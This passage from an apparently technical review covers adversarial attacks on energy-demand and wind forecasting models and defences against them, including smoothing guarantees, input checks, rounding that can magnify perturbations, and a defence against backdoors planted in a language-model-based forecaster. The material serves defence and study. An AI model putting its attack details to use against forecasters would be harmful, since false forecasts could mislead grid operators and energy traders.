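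The defended models were more accurate than the undefended one on clean data, so these results do not show the trade-off seen in the wind power study. They show again that the ratio of error after an attack to error before it can mislead. Under the largest deterministic attack on the electricity data, the mini-max model's error grew 3.5-fold and the undefended model's grew 2.9-fold, but the mini-max model had the lower error both before and after the attack.

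Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for smoothing that holds for perturbations of any size. With $d$ series, an attack can change any cumulative probability of the smoothed forecast by at most $\sqrt d\,\|\delta\|/\sigma$, where $\|\delta\|$ is the $L_2$ length of the perturbation. With ten series and $\sigma=0.5$, altering two readings by 0.15 each gives a limit of 1.34. A probability can't change by more than 1, so the guarantee is informative only for tiny perturbations.

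### Checking and cleaning the data

An operator can also check the forecaster's inputs or forecasts without changing the forecaster. A check for implausible forecasts works mainly against untargeted attacks, because semi-targeted and targeted attackers can choose believable values. A check on the inputs depends less directly on the attacker's goal, but *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check* warns that many detectors are trained on adversarial examples and are vulnerable to attacks that were not in their training data. Anyone who trains a detector on untargeted attacks should therefore test it on the other two kinds too.

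Other defences clean the input before it reaches the forecaster, for example by compressing it, storing it with less precision or reconstructing it with a generative model. Reduced precision can remove a small perturbation or magnify it. If the operator rounds wind speeds to whole metres per second, an attacker who raises a reading from 6.1 to 6.4 achieves nothing, because both round to 6. Raising a reading from 6.4 to 6.6, however, moves the rounded value from 6 to 7, so a change of 0.2 becomes a change of 1. With a budget of 0.5 metres per second, the attacker can move almost every rounded reading by a full step, either up or down depending on the original reading. Kirman Tokgoz and colleagues note that defences for energy forecasts often involve a trade-off between robustness, accuracy and computation.

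Checking the data suits large pretrained forecasters because the operator does not have to retrain them. *Detect, Repair and Audit* (2026) proposes such a defence for TimesFM, TimeGPT and TimeLLM. The defence uses several software agents and is designed for virtual power plants, which trade the output of many small energy sources as if they were one plant. False meter readings could bias the forecasts and lead to bad trades, so the paper argues that protecting the forecasting model alone is not enough.

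Some recent defences have similar aims but address different problems. *TimeGuard* (2026) protects forecasters against backdoors planted during training. These forecasters include one built on a language model with seven billion parameters, which takes 43 per cent longer to train with the defence. *Fortifying Time Series* (2026) offers guarantees for models that detect anomalies, not for forecasters.

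*MorphStrata* (2026) applies a moving-target defence to time-series models. The operator keeps several altered copies of a model and varies which one responds, so the attacker does not know which to attack. The defence is weaker if perturbations made for one copy also work on the others. Attacks would probably transfer more easily between these copies than between the different architectures in Su and colleagues' transfer tests, because the copies are more alike.
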